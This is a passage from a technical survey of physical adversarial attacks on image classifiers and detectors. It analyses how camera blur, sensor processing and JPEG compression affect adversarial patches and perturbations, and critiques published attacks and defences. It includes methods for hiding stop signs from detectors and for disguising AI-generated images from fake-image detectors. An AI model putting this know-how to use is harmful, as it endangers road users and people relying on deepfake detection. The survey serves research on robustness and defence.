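| 4 pixels | 1.6 cm | 22%, with light and dark reversed |
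| 6 pixels | 2.4 cm | 3% |
| 12 pixels | 4.8 cm | 65% |
| 24 pixels | 9.6 cm | 91% |
| 48 pixels | 19.2 cm | 98% |

Stripes with a period near 6 pixels vanish because the smear covers almost exactly one light and one dark stripe. When the period is 4 pixels, the smear covers about one and a half periods, and the stripes reappear with light and dark swapped. If the attack depends on where the light stripes are, the reversed pattern could move the network's output away from what the attacker intended.

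Motion blur affects detail only along the direction of motion. Horizontal stripes on the same shirt would be unaffected, except by the wearer's up-and-down movement while walking.

At 8 metres the smear is only 2.9 pixels long, but the stripes are also half as wide in the image. The smear covers 23 millimetres of the shirt at any distance, so distance does not make motion blur any worse for the pattern. A shutter time of 1/1,000 of a second would cut the smear to 1.4 millimetres but increase noise.

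### Distance and downscaling

A pattern of width *W* at distance *d* spans *FW*/*d* pixels. With the same camera, a 40-centimetre patch is 100 pixels wide at 4 metres and 20 pixels wide at 20 metres. Software then shrinks the frame to the network's input size. Reducing the frame's width from 1,920 pixels to 640 leaves the patch about 33 pixels wide at 4 metres and 7 at 20 metres.

Stripes need at least two pixels per period, one light and one dark. At 20 metres, each pixel of the network's input covers 6 centimetres, so the network cannot resolve stripes with a period below 12 centimetres. At that period, only about three pairs of stripes fit on the patch.

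Good resizing software averages neighbouring pixels before it discards any, which adds another mild blur. In the walking example, averaging over three pixels lowers the contrast of the 24-pixel stripes from 91% to about 89%, and of the 12-pixel stripes from 65% to about 60%. Software that just keeps every third pixel turns stripes with a period of 4 pixels into false stripes with a period of 12. A capture model should therefore use the same resizing method as the system under attack.

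Distance and software also shrink the pattern at different points in the chain. Distance averages light, because each sensor pixel adds up the light that falls on its area, whereas resizing software usually averages encoded values. Shrinking the patch file to imitate distance produces the same 27-level error as in the earlier example wherever fine, high-contrast detail merges. This may partly explain why simulations that only scale the pattern down look less realistic as distance grows, as Cheng and colleagues found.

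The usual remedy is to make the pattern coarser. Many attacks do this with the penalty that Thys and colleagues put on differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation:

$$L_{TV}=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{(\Delta_x p)^2+(\Delta_y p)^2}$$

Here Δₓ*p* is the difference between a pixel of the patch and its neighbour to the right, and Δ_y *p* is the difference between that pixel and the one below. Thys and colleagues mention that a camera may blur the patch slightly, but they do not include blur in their random transformations, so this penalty is their main protection against it.

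*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* groups the patch's pixels into regions at every step of the optimisation and gives each region the mean colour of its pixels. Backpropagation then spreads the gradient evenly over each region. On digital images, the detector's average precision fell to 25% with the patch by Thys and colleagues, and to 22% and 16% with two clustered patches. It fell only to 31% when a patch was clustered after training, so the clustering needs to happen during optimisation. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions had little effect.

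In the physical test, the team showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The clustered patches outperformed the older one at most distances. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, though with large, irregular jumps. The detector's confidence also fell with distance for figures without a patch.

### Rolling shutter

Most consumer cameras expose the rows of a picture one after another. If reading a row takes *t*ᵣ seconds, row *y* begins its exposure at *t*₀ + (*y* − 1)*t*ᵣ. Anything moving sideways therefore appears to lean. The walking person is 1.7 metres tall and covers 425 rows. If each row takes 20 microseconds to read, the camera records the feet 8.5 milliseconds after the head, by which time the person has moved 3 pixels. The random tilts and changes of perspective in ordinary EOT should roughly cover such a small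 lean.

Flickering light has a stronger effect, because each row records the brightness at a different moment and the picture fills with horizontal stripes. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues used a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice, and optimised the flicker so that the stripes fool a classifier. Their model of the camera is

$$I(x,y)=I_{\text{amb}}(x,y)+I_{\text{sig}}(x,y)\,g(y+\delta),\qquad g(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} f_{y+k}$$

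Here *I*_amb is the image under room light alone, and *I*_sig is what the lamp adds at full power. Time is measured in steps of one row readout. *f*_y is the lamp's brightness in the step when row *y* begins its exposure, and each exposure lasts *n* steps. The optimiser draws the offset δ at random because the lamp and the camera are not synchronised. The function *g* is a moving average of the signal, with the same equal-weight kernel as steady motion blur, but applied down the rows. The team added the contributions of the two light sources in linear light and then applied the tone curve. Every step is differentiable, so the classifier's gradient can propagate back to the light signal.

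Longer exposures preserve less of the signal. The camera took about 10 microseconds per row, and resizing merged 12 sensor rows into one, so each row of the network's input corresponded to 120 microseconds. An exposure of 1/2,000 of a second therefore blurs the stripes over about 4 rows, 1/750 over 11 rows and 1/250 over 33 rows.

Sayles and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the classifier gave the label they had chosen. The attack succeeded in about 94% of real photographs at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. When the camera position varied, the success rate was 84% at 1/2,000 and 72% at 1/750. Success rates in simulation generally followed the same trend. But the team optimised a separate signal for each exposure setting, so an attacker must know the setting, and a printed patch cannot adapt in this way.

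### How much blur a patch can take

Even a very small blur can defeat a patch that nobody prepared for it. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, trained patches of 70 by 70 pixels to make a classifier see a chosen object in images of 224 by 224 pixels. Some of the patches could use only part of the brightness range, to be less conspicuous. Shao then either blurred the patch with a Gaussian kernel of 3 by 3 pixels or shifted its colour, and pasted it into 1,000 images. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

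| Brightness range of the patch | Unchanged | 3×3 Gaussian blur | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrestricted) | 89.4% | 47.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 22.7% | 87.9% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 10.1% | 75.3% |

With the common weights of 1, 2 and 1 in each direction, such a kernel keeps 85% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, 50% at every 4 pixels and none at every 2. The patches must therefore have relied on detail only a few pixels wide. The blur weakened patches with a narrow brightness range the most, probably because they had less contrast to begin with.

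Shao concludes that local texture matters most and that a patch does not need a specific colour. The first conclusion fits the numbers, at least for these patches. The second is too broad, because the "colour shift" added the same amount to red, green and blue, which changes the patch's brightness but preserves every difference between neighbouring pixels. The coloured lamps in the experiment by Schack and colleagues removed such differences, and they did defeat a patch.

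The test was digital, and the training included neither blur nor a penalty on fine detail. In the same paper, enlarging the most restricted patch from 70 to 112 pixels by interpolation raised its success from 74% to 88%. Enlarging the patch makes it cover more of the image and widens its details.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, used a printed texture on an object to attack models that recognise or predict actions in video. In simulation, the attack held up fairly well against changes in brightness, noise and JPEG compression, but stronger blur weakened it, particularly when the model had to predict the next action. In real recordings, the printed texture caused errors in 32% of the predictions that the model otherwise got right, the same share as when the team inserted the texture digitally. The blur in those recordings was apparently too mild to weaken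 the attack much.

Smooth patches can survive real motion blur. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for detectors that look for cars from above, put printed patches on three palm-sized model cars and filmed them in motion. The attack's training included a total-variation penalty, which favours smooth patches, and random changes in size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise, but no simulated blur. The patch lowered average confidence from 0.92 to 0.11 for an undefended detector and from 0.95 to 0.23 for a detector adapted to the site. This shows that a smoothness penalty can sometimes replace a blur model, but not how much blur such a patch withstands, because the test used only three toy cars and did not measure the smear in pixels.

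### Blur as a trigger

Some attacks use blur as the perturbation. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) computes a movement whose blur makes a classifier err, and *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (2021) does the same for trackers. Both note that realistic motion blur weights every instant of the exposure equally, which constrains the optimisation.

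Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *TPatch*, combined blur with a printed patch. The patch is harmless in a sharp picture and fools the network only when the camera blurs it in a particular way. The attacker causes this blur with sound that disturbs the motion sensor of the camera's image stabiliser. The core of the objective is

$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{pos}}+\lambda L_{\text{neg}}\big]$$

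*L*_pos is small when the network makes the intended error on the blurred picture, and *L*_neg is small when it is correct on the sharp one. Both can be small at once because the blur removes detail in one direction and keeps it in the other, so a single print can produce quite different patterns in the sharp and blurred pictures. The simulated blur averages shifted copies of the picture in linear light. To match it to a real camera, Zhu and colleagues photographed a scene with and without the disturbance and searched for the kernel that turned one picture into the other.

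In simulation, they counted a success only if the network was wrong on the blurred picture but right on the sharp one. They succeeded in 88% of attempts to hide an object from a detector, 92% of attempts to make it report an object that was not there, and 86% of attempts to change a classifier's label. Success also depended on patch size. Against one detector, it jumped when the patch reached 32 pixels across and again at 64, probably because that detector works at three scales.

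The trigger is quite specific to the strength and direction of the blur. One patch, trained for blur of strength 18 pixels in three neighbouring directions, worked in 54%, 97% and 87% of cases in those directions. At half the strength, its success rate never exceeded 10%, and it never worked in the other three directions tested. Simulated blur from driving at 40 to 60 kilometres per hour never set a patch off, and blur five times as strong did so in 5% of cases.

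On closed roads, the team filmed printed patches from a slow-moving vehicle and reported the success rate in the best 150 consecutive frames, a generous measure. When its designers knew the detector, the patch hid a stop sign in 100% of those frames and created a false one in 86%. Similar blur without a patch hid the sign in only 3%, so blur alone does not explain the result.

A patch that has to change its effect when blur appears depends much more on an accurate blur model than an ordinary patch, which only has to keep working despite the blur. A simple convolution in linear light was accurate enough for this attack, at least with a camera whose blur the attackers had measured beforehand.

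## Demosaicing, denoising and tone processing

The ISP turns the sensor's RAW readings into a colour picture. Most of its stages rescale a perturbation together with the rest of the picture. Demosaicing and denoising damage it more because they discard fine detail, which makes up much of a faint perturbation.

The order of the stages varies. Phan and colleagues describe a typical ISP as white balance, demosaicing, denoising, colour and tone correction, and then compression. But both hardware ISPs in their experiments, the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, reduce noise before demosaicing, and the Myriad 2 does so again afterwards. Noise is easier to remove before demosaicing because its distribution in a RAW image is simple, according to *MSSIDD* (2024), a dataset for training denoisers across different sensors.

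### Black level and white balance

A sensor's reading in complete darkness is usually slightly above zero. The ISP subtracts this black level *b* and divides by the distance to the white level *w*:

$$x=\frac{z-b}{w-b}$$

This step rescales the perturbation and the picture equally, and its derivative is constant. Noise makes some dark readings negative. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021), a method for reconstructing 3D scenes from RAW photographs, keeps these negative values at this stage. An ISP that clips them to zero makes dark areas slightly too bright on average and sets the gradient to zero at the clipped pixels.

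White balance then multiplies each reading by a gain for its colour, so that white objects look white. Cameras typically adjust the red and blue gains. A red gain of 2 doubles both the perturbation and the noise in the red readings. Any red reading above half of the sensor's range then exceeds the white level and clips.

With fixed white-balance gains, the derivative is the gain. With automatic white balance, the gains depend on the picture. The grey-world method, for example, assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey. Suppose a patch with a red value of 0.6 and a green value of 0.1 fills a tenth of the frame, and the rest of the frame averages 0.2 in both. The whole frame averages 0.24 in red and 0.19 in green, so the method multiplies every red value, both in the patch and around it, by 0.19/0.24, or 0.79. An optimiser that treats the gains as constants misses this effect, although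 averages are easy to differentiate.

### Demosaicing

In the Bayer mosaic that Phan and colleagues used, red and green pixels alternate in one row, and green and blue pixels alternate in the next. Half of all pixels therefore measure green, a quarter red and a quarter blue, and each pixel lacks values for the other two colours.

Bilinear demosaicing fills them in with averages of the nearest pixels that measured the colour. Let *M*_R be 1 at red pixels and 0 elsewhere, and define *M*_G and *M*_B in the same way. Then

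$$\hat R=K_{1}*(M_R\,x),\qquad \hat G=K_{2}*(M_G\,x),\qquad \hat B=K_{1}*(M_B\,x)$$

$$K_{1}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{2}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A red pixel keeps its own red reading, because the kernel's central weight is 1 and no other red pixel lies within the kernel. A pixel between two red ones gets the average of their readings, and a pixel in the middle of four red ones gets the average of all four. The operation is linear, so gradients pass through it easily.

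Demosaicing cannot produce every possible picture, because a sensor with *N* pixels records *N* values and the finished picture has 3*N*. The outputs of a linear demosaicer therefore span only a third of the dimensions in which a digital attack can change the picture. A perturbation that sets red, green and blue independently at every pixel will usually lie mostly outside that subspace.

Demosaicing fails on detail that is too fine, such as alternating red and blue vertical stripes one sensor pixel wide. In this mosaic, red pixels occur only in even columns and blue pixels only in odd ones. If the red stripes fall on the even columns and the blue stripes on the odd ones, every red and blue pixel receives full light, and the demosaicer renders the whole area as bright in both colours. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, the red pixels receive only blue light and the blue pixels only red, so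 they all record black.

| Stripes one pixel wide | True average (R, G, B) | After demosaicing | After a shift of one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 0.5, 0, 0.5 (dark purple) | 1, 0, 1 (bright magenta) | 0, 0, 0 (black) |
| Black and white | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (grey) | 1, about 0.5, 0 (orange) | 0, about 0.5, 1 (blue) |

The red and blue stripes disappear in both positions. The black and white stripes turn into false colour, leaving only weak stripes in the green channel. An attacker who cannot place a pattern to within one sensor pixel cannot choose between the two outcomes. EOT with random shifts should therefore push the optimiser towards coarser detail, if the capture model includes the mosaic.

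In practice the effect is milder, because the lens and the anti-aliasing filter blur such stripes before they reach the mosaic. Resizing the image for the network also removes most detail this fine. But false colour can survive resizing, because it tints the whole striped area.

Better demosaicers estimate an edge's direction and interpolate along it. The choice of direction is discrete, so the gradient reflects only interpolation along the chosen direction, and a small change to the adversarial pattern can change which direction is chosen.

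### Moiré in photographs of screens

Photographing a screen produces false colour on a larger scale, because the camera samples the screen's grid of red, green and blue subpixels with a grid of its own. If one screen pixel covers 2.1 sensor pixels and the Bayer mosaic repeats every 2, the alignment between the two grids repeats every 2 × 2.1/0.1 = 42 sensor pixels. This causes moiré, broad coloured bands that are not on the screen.

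Niu, Guo and Wang (2021), in *Moiré Attack (MA)*, photographed four displays with three cameras from several angles. They show examples in which the photograph made a classifier err, but give no error rate. They then wrote a simulation of the process by hand:

1. Resize the image to the screen.
2. Replace each pixel with a block of nine subpixels, three of each colour.
3. Rotate the result by up to 45 degrees and add perspective and lens distortion.
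4. Sample it with a Bayer mosaic.
5. Add a perturbation δ of at most ε levels in place of sensor noise.
6. Demosaic bilinearly and apply a standard denoiser.

Niu and colleagues describe the whole simulation as differentiable, but their pseudocode applies the last step only once, after the attack has optimised δ. They tested compression on the finished images rather than simulating it as part of the chain.

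The attack made the classifier Inception-V3 misclassify all 5,000 images that it had originally recognised, even with ε = 2. With ε = 4, it made the classifier choose the target label "hen" in 97.0% of cases. Rotating the images caused errors in only 12%, and rotating and darkening them caused errors in 16%.

These controls omit the most important case, the simulated moiré without an optimised δ. Several results suggest that the moiré caused much of the attack's success. The finished images fooled five other classifiers in 93% to 98% of cases, compared with 12% to 31% for ordinary perturbations. After strong JPEG compression (quality 20), the attack still succeeded in 94% of cases, compared with 28% for a standard attack. When Niu and colleagues added the perturbation after demosaicing instead of before, the figure was still 86%. A large, visible distortion would explain both the transfer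 and the resistance to compression.

The attack is also hard to carry out physically, because an attacker can't control a sensor's noise pixel by pixel. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for attacks meant to produce a particular label. An attacker who uses a screen may still produce moiré, but the pattern depends on the camera's position to within a fraction of a screen pixel.

### Denoising

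Denoisers have to separate noise from detail, and both a faint perturbation and noise consist of small differences between neighbouring pixels. The bilateral filter, which Phan and colleagues used in one of their software ISPs, shows the consequence. It replaces each pixel *x*ᵢⱼ with a weighted average of its neighbours *x*ᵤᵥ:

$$\tilde x_{ij}=\frac{1}{W_{ij}}\sum_{u,v}G_{\sigma_s}\big(\lVert(u,v)-(i,j)\rVert\big)\;G_{\sigma_r}\big(\lVert x_{uv}-x_{ij}\rVert\big)\;x_{uv}$$

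*W*ᵢⱼ is the sum of the weights, and *G*_σ(*d*) = exp(−*d*²/2σ²). The first weight falls with distance and the second with the difference in value. Phan and colleagues set σ_s to 1 pixel, σ_r to 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the window to 13 by 13 pixels.

Where neighbours differ by much less than 0.138, the second weight is close to 1 and the filter acts as an ordinary blur. Across a strong edge, the second weight is close to zero, so each side averages only with itself. For stripes one pixel wide in a single-channel image, these settings give:

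| Difference between stripes | Contrast left after the filter |
|---|---|
| 0.054 | 5% |
| 0.138 | 26% |
| 0.276 | 77% |
| 0.414 | 98% |
| 0.76 | practically 100% |

The top row corresponds to a perturbation of 8/255 either side of mid-grey, and the bottom row to a patch whose stripes reflect 4% and 80% of the light. The filter nearly erases the perturbation but leaves the patch intact. The faint stripes keep about 93% of their contrast if they repeat every 16 pixels instead of every 2. A pattern can therefore survive this denoiser if it is either coarse or high in contrast.

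Cameras usually denoise more heavily at high gain, so a faint perturbation in dim light is subject to both stronger noise and stronger filtering. Many cameras also smooth colour more than brightness, because viewers notice the loss of colour detail less. The Myriad 2 has separate filters for colour and brightness, so it may affect a perturbation in colour alone differently from one in brightness.

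An attacker can differentiate through the bilateral filter because it is a smooth function of its input. Its gradient includes a term for how the filter's weights change with the pixel values. Raising the contrast of a stripe reduces how much the filter blurs it, so this term pushes the optimiser towards stronger patterns. Median and sigma filters are harder to optimise through. A median filter outputs one of the values in its window, so the gradient reaches only that pixel. A sigma filter averages only the neighbours whose values lie within a threshold of the centre pixel's value, and the gradient contains no information about which pixels would cross that threshold.

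### Colour matrix, tone curve and sharpening

The colour filters of different sensors let through slightly different mixtures of light. A 3 × 3 matrix converts the sensor's colours to standard ones, and manufacturers typically supply one matrix for daylight and another for night. An illustrative matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.7&-0.5&-0.2\\-0.2&1.5&-0.3\\0&-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, so grey stays grey and a perturbation that affects only brightness is unchanged. A perturbation that raises red by 0.01 and lowers green by 0.01 becomes +0.022 in red and −0.017 in green, which nearly doubles the contrast between them. The noise in that contrast grows by the same factor, so the perturbation is no easier to detect. In the backward pass, the optimiser multiplies the gradient by the transposed matrix.

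The matrix loses information only when its output clips. A very vivid green of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) becomes (−0.25, 1.15, −0.25), and the ISP clips all three values. Small variations within such an area disappear, and the gradient becomes zero. Coloured lamps and some screens are vivid enough to cause this, but most printed colours are too dull.

The tone curve comes next. For the usual curve *v* = *x*^(1/2.2), the slope is

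$$\frac{dv}{dx}=\frac{1}{2.2}\,x^{\frac{1}{2.2}-1}$$

The tone curve has a slope of 2.3 at 5% brightness and 0.66 at 50%, so it magnifies small changes in dark areas and shrinks them in bright ones. If an attacker adds a fixed amount of light, with a projector for instance, the pixel values change about 3.5 times as much at 5% brightness as at 50%.

A print, by contrast, changes the encoded value more at higher brightness, because ink changes reflected light by a percentage. A print that reflects 10% more light raises the encoded value by about 3 levels of 255 at 5% brightness and by about 8 levels at 50%. At each brightness, the tone curve scales the noise and the perturbation by the same factor.

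The slope grows without limit as brightness approaches zero. At a brightness of 0.0001 it is about 69, so a few nearly black pixels can dominate the gradient. *End-to-end Rain Streak Removal with RAW Images* (2023), which trains a network to remove rain from photographs, avoids infinite values by setting pixels darker than a small minimum ε to ε before applying the curve, which makes the gradient zero for those pixels.

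Many cameras add a second, S-shaped curve for contrast. A simple version, 3*x*² − 2*x*³, has a slope of 1.5 in the middle and zero at both ends, so it increases the contrast of patterns in the mid-tones and reduces it near black and white. The curves used in real cameras are mostly secret. *End-to-end Rain Streak Removal with RAW Images* uses one curve to make its training data and three others for testing. An attacker could similarly vary the curve by drawing it at random during optimisation. Brooks and colleagues note that work on denoising often overlooks gain, colour correction and tone mapping, despite their large effect. The Myriad 2 also uses local tone mapping, which adjusts each region according to its surroundings, so the contrast of a patch depends partly on what is next to it.

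Sharpening usually adds back the difference between the picture and a blurred copy:

$$v'=v+k\,(v-h*v)$$

If the blur *h* leaves a fraction *m* of a pattern's contrast, sharpening multiplies that contrast by 1 + *k*(1 − *m*). For example, if the lens has halved the contrast of some stripes and *h* would halve it again, sharpening with *k* = 1 raises their contrast from 50% of the original to 75%. With the same *k*, stripes that the denoiser has reduced to 5% recover to 10% at most. Sharpening is linear and easy to differentiate, but it can push pixels on either side of a strong edge past black or white, where they clip.

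### Reprocessing images as a defence

If an ISP damages faint perturbations, a defender could run suspicious pictures through one again. Kühr and colleagues list the processing of RAW images through different ISPs among the ways to weaken adversarial perturbations in vehicles. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2022), in *All You Need is RAW*, built a defence for ordinary colour images, where no RAW data is available. A network *F* first estimates the RAW image. A learned ISP *G* and a conventional ISP *S* then each turn the estimate into a colour image, and the defence mixes the two:

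$$I'=\omega\,G(F(I))+(1-\omega)\,S(F(I)),\qquad \omega=0.7$$

*S* demosaics the image, balances its colours, enhances its contrast and applies a gamma curve. *F* and *G* are trained on pairs of real RAW and colour photographs of street scenes, without any adversarial images.

The main tests measured how many ImageNet pictures the classifier ResNet-101 still recognised after an attack. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats small gradient steps and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. With a limit of 4/255, the classifier recognised 66% of the attacked images after the RAW defence, 50% after the best of six other preprocessing defences, and 22% after JPEG compression. The defence also worked on an object detector without retraining. Under the same kind of attack, the detector's mean average precision on the Pascal VOC dataset was 60% with the RAW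 defence and 47% with the best alternative.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the statistics of real RAW images, which *F* and *G* learn. When they trained on synthetic RAW images instead, accuracy under PGD fell from 66% to 47%. They also replaced the RAW estimate with images from later stages of the ISP, and accuracy fell from 65% with RAW to 60% with demosaiced images and 51% with gamma-corrected images.

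Skipping the mosaic reduced accuracy the most. This fits the argument about dimensions, since an image with one value per pixel cannot hold two thirds of the perturbation. But half of the images were still recognised without converting them back to RAW, so much of the protection must come from passing the picture through a network that reproduces it imperfectly. The choice of ISP made little difference. Under a weaker attack, accuracy was 64% with *S* alone, 65% with *G* alone and 66% with the mixture.

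In all these tests the attacker ignored the defence. Zhang and colleagues also tried attackers who took it into account:

| Attack | Defence | Images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone, limit 4/255 | *F*, *G* and *S* | 66% |
| PGD through the differentiable parts, limit 4/255 | *F* and *G* only | 2% |
| PGD through the differentiable parts, limit 4/255 | *F*, *G* and *S* | 64% |
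| BPDA | *F*, *G* and *S* | 14% |
| BPDA | Randomised version | 39% |

Without *S*, accuracy fell to between 1% and 12% across six kinds of attack that differentiate through the defence. *S* mainly prevents the attacker from computing a gradient, though Zhang and colleagues take the 64% in the third row as evidence for the benefit of a conventional ISP. The standard way to attack a defence without a usable gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which generalises the straight-through estimator. It runs the real defence forwards but computes gradients through a differentiable substitute, which need not be the identity. Under BPDA, accuracy fell to 14%.

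The randomised version repeats the whole process between 0 and 20 times, adding noise each time. It raised accuracy under BPDA to 39% but lowered it by a few percentage points under most other attacks. The main results table of *All You Need is RAW* combines this 39% with the unmodified defence's higher scores on the other attacks in one row, so no single version achieved all the scores in that row.

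Even 39% is probably too high. The usual way to attack a randomised defence is to combine BPDA with EOT, which *Stochastic Security* (2020) calls the strongest known attack on preprocessing defences. The attacker runs the defence many times on the same image and averages the gradients. Zhang and colleagues do not report averaging gradients or specify which substitute they used for BPDA. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined a series of published defences, suggests approximating only the step that has no gradient. Here an attacker could use *S* in the forward pass and the gradient of *G* in the backward pass, since both turn the same RAW estimate into a colour image. Independent researchers do not appear to have tried this on the RAW defence, so its robustness to a determined attacker remains unproven.

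The results are even weaker evidence about physical attacks, because all the perturbations were added directly to finished image files and had never passed through a camera. A printed pattern that has survived one ISP will probably survive a second, similar one.

### Camera traces in generated images

Real photographs carry traces of the sensor and the ISP, and AI-generated images do not. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ISPCloak*, add imitations of these traces to generated images so that detectors take them for photographs. The method needs no optimisation and no access to the detector:

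1. A denoising network estimates the fine residue that the image generator left behind, and the method subtracts part of it, mainly in textured areas.
2. A second network converts the picture to RAW.
3. The method adds shot noise and read noise, and limits the change to each RAW value to 0.006.
4. The second network converts the result back to a colour picture.

The second network comes from *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021), which replaces the camera's lossy processing with a learned version that runs in both directions. All of this happens in software, although Zhao and colleagues call it physical camouflage.

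They tested four detectors on generated images from GenImage and WildFake and on manipulated faces from FaceForensics++. They do not define their success rate, but it is presumably the share of fake images that the detector classifies as real. For comparison, they ran PGD on a substitute network and tested the resulting images on the same detectors.

| Detector | ISPCloak, GenImage | PGD, GenImage | ISPCloak, WildFake | ISPCloak, FaceForensics++ |
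|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 86.6% | 80.7% | 97.1% | 82.6% |
| SAFE | 81.5% | 69.1% | 99.7% | 95.6% |
| C2P-CLIP | 81.2% | 77.7% | 75.1% | 64.5% |
| LGrad | 59.1% | 40.7% | 54.9% | 87.7% |

ISPCloak also changed the pictures less than PGD and took 32 seconds for 1,000 images, while attacks based on diffusion models took more than 40 minutes. But PGD, which does not imitate a camera, came within six percentage points of ISPCloak on two of the detectors.

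Zhao and colleagues conclude that the detectors mistake the added noise for the signature of real hardware, but their tests with parts of the method removed support this only weakly. The figures below are for SAFE on GenImage. The last column is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by 6 decibels each time the change to the picture doubles.

| Version | Success rate | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
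| Residue removed, no noise, no ISP | 38.4% | 53.0 dB |
| Residue removed, ISP, no noise | 39.3% | 51.5 dB |
| Noise without the ISP | 62.7% | 44.3 dB |
| Noise with the ISP, limit halved to 0.003 | 66.1% | 43.8 dB |
| Full method | 81.5% | 35.6 dB |
| Full method with read noise only | 80.6% | 35.5 dB |
| Full method with shot noise only | 46.3% | 35.7 dB |

Zhao and colleagues compared the full method with noise that skips the ISP and attributed the 19-percentage-point difference in success to the ISP. However, the full method also changes the picture almost three times as much. When they halved its perturbation limit, the picture changed about as much as it did without the ISP, and the difference in success shrank to 3 points. Passing a picture through the ISP without noise raised success by only 1 point. Most of the ISP's apparent benefit therefore seems to come from a stronger perturbation.

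The type of noise also matters. Shot noise, which grows with brightness, worked much worse on its own than read noise, although both changed the picture by the same amount. This is unexpected because Zhao and colleagues consider shot noise the trace most characteristic of a real sensor.

The full method may not preserve the link between noise and brightness. If all the published settings use the same scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.075 before the method clips it to ±0.006. About 94% of the noise values would then be exactly +0.006 or −0.006, regardless of how bright the pixel is. This would also explain why doubling or halving the noise settings had only a moderate effect.

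The experiments show that these detectors are fragile under faint, fine noise, whether or not it resembles a camera's. They do not establish how far the detectors rely on camera traces. A more direct test would be to remove the noise from genuine photographs and check whether the detectors then classify them as fake. The experiments also omit the success rate for untouched images, so it is unclear how many of the 38% in the table's first row would have evaded SAFE unmodified.

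## JPEG and video compression

Most cameras compress the finished picture before storing or sending it. Like a denoiser, a JPEG encoder mainly discards fine, low-contrast detail. But it does this by rounding, which erases some patterns, leaves others almost unchanged and strengthens a few.

### How JPEG works

Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, describes the encoder's steps:

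1. It converts red, green and blue into a brightness channel, *Y* = 0.299*R* + 0.587*G* + 0.114*B*, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr.
2. It halves the resolution of the colour channels in both directions (chroma subsampling).
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns. This is the discrete cosine transform (DCT).
4. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number.
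5. It packs these numbers into a file without further loss.

For a block *B*, the strength of the pattern with *u* half-waves across and *v* half-waves down is the coefficient

$$F_{uv}=\tfrac14\,\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}B_{xy}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where α(0) = 1/√2 and every other α is 1. With a step size *Q*ᵤᵥ, the decoder recovers

$$\hat F_{uv}=Q_{uv}\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F_{uv}}{Q_{uv}}\right)$$

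and reverses the other steps. Nearly all of the loss comes from this rounding and from chroma subsampling.

The quality setting scales the table. At quality 50, the standard steps for brightness run from 10 for coarse patterns to 121 for fine ones. Quality 25 roughly doubles them and quality 75 roughly halves them. Encoders may use their own tables, so the same quality number can correspond to different steps. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019), which simulates a camera and a photo-sharing service for image forensics, uses a JPEG model whose output at quality 50 is about as faithful as the standard encoder's at quality 80.

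### A worked example

In a flat grey block, every coefficient except the average is zero. Adding a brightness pattern that alternates as fast as possible in both directions, with an amplitude of 8 levels, produces a coefficient of 4 × 8 = 32. The step for that coefficient at quality 50 is 99, and 32/99 = 0.32 rounds to zero, so the decoder returns a flat block.

If the pattern instead changes from light to dark once across the block, its coefficient is 8 × 8/√2, or about 45. The step for this pattern is only 11. The encoder rounds 45/11 = 4.1 to 4, the decoder recovers 44, and 97% of the pattern survives.

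The same calculation for other patterns and qualities gives less regular results:

| Pattern with amplitude 8 | Coefficient | Left at quality 75 | Left at quality 50 | Left at quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 half-wave across, 0 down | 45 | 106% | 97% | 97% |
| 7 half-waves across, 0 down | 45 | 69% | 135% | 0% |
| 3 half-waves across, 3 down | 32 | 94% | 91% | 181% |
| 7 half-waves across, 7 down | 32 | 156% | 0% | 0% |

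A pattern grows stronger when its coefficient is just over half a quantization step, because the encoder rounds the coefficient up to a full step. A perturbation that depends on exact proportions between several fine patterns can therefore work at one quality setting and fail at the next.

JPEG removes more fine detail from colour than from brightness. At quality 50, vertical stripes in a colour channel disappear if they repeat every 8 pixels or less, while brightness stripes of the same amplitude survive even when they repeat every 2.3 pixels.

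A textured block already has some coefficient *c* at the pattern's frequency, so the encoder rounds (*c* + 32)/99 instead of 32/99. If *c* is 30, the photograph alone gives 0.30, which rounds to 0, and the photograph with the pattern gives 0.63, which rounds to 1. Adding the pattern therefore changes the decoded coefficient from 0 to 99.

The finest coefficients in photographs are mostly small. If they vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10, the pattern pushes *c* across a rounding threshold in only about 4% of blocks. If *c* were equally likely to lie anywhere between two thresholds, this would happen in about a third of blocks, and the average change would be exactly 32. Texture would then preserve the pattern on average, just as sensor noise preserves fractions of a pixel level.

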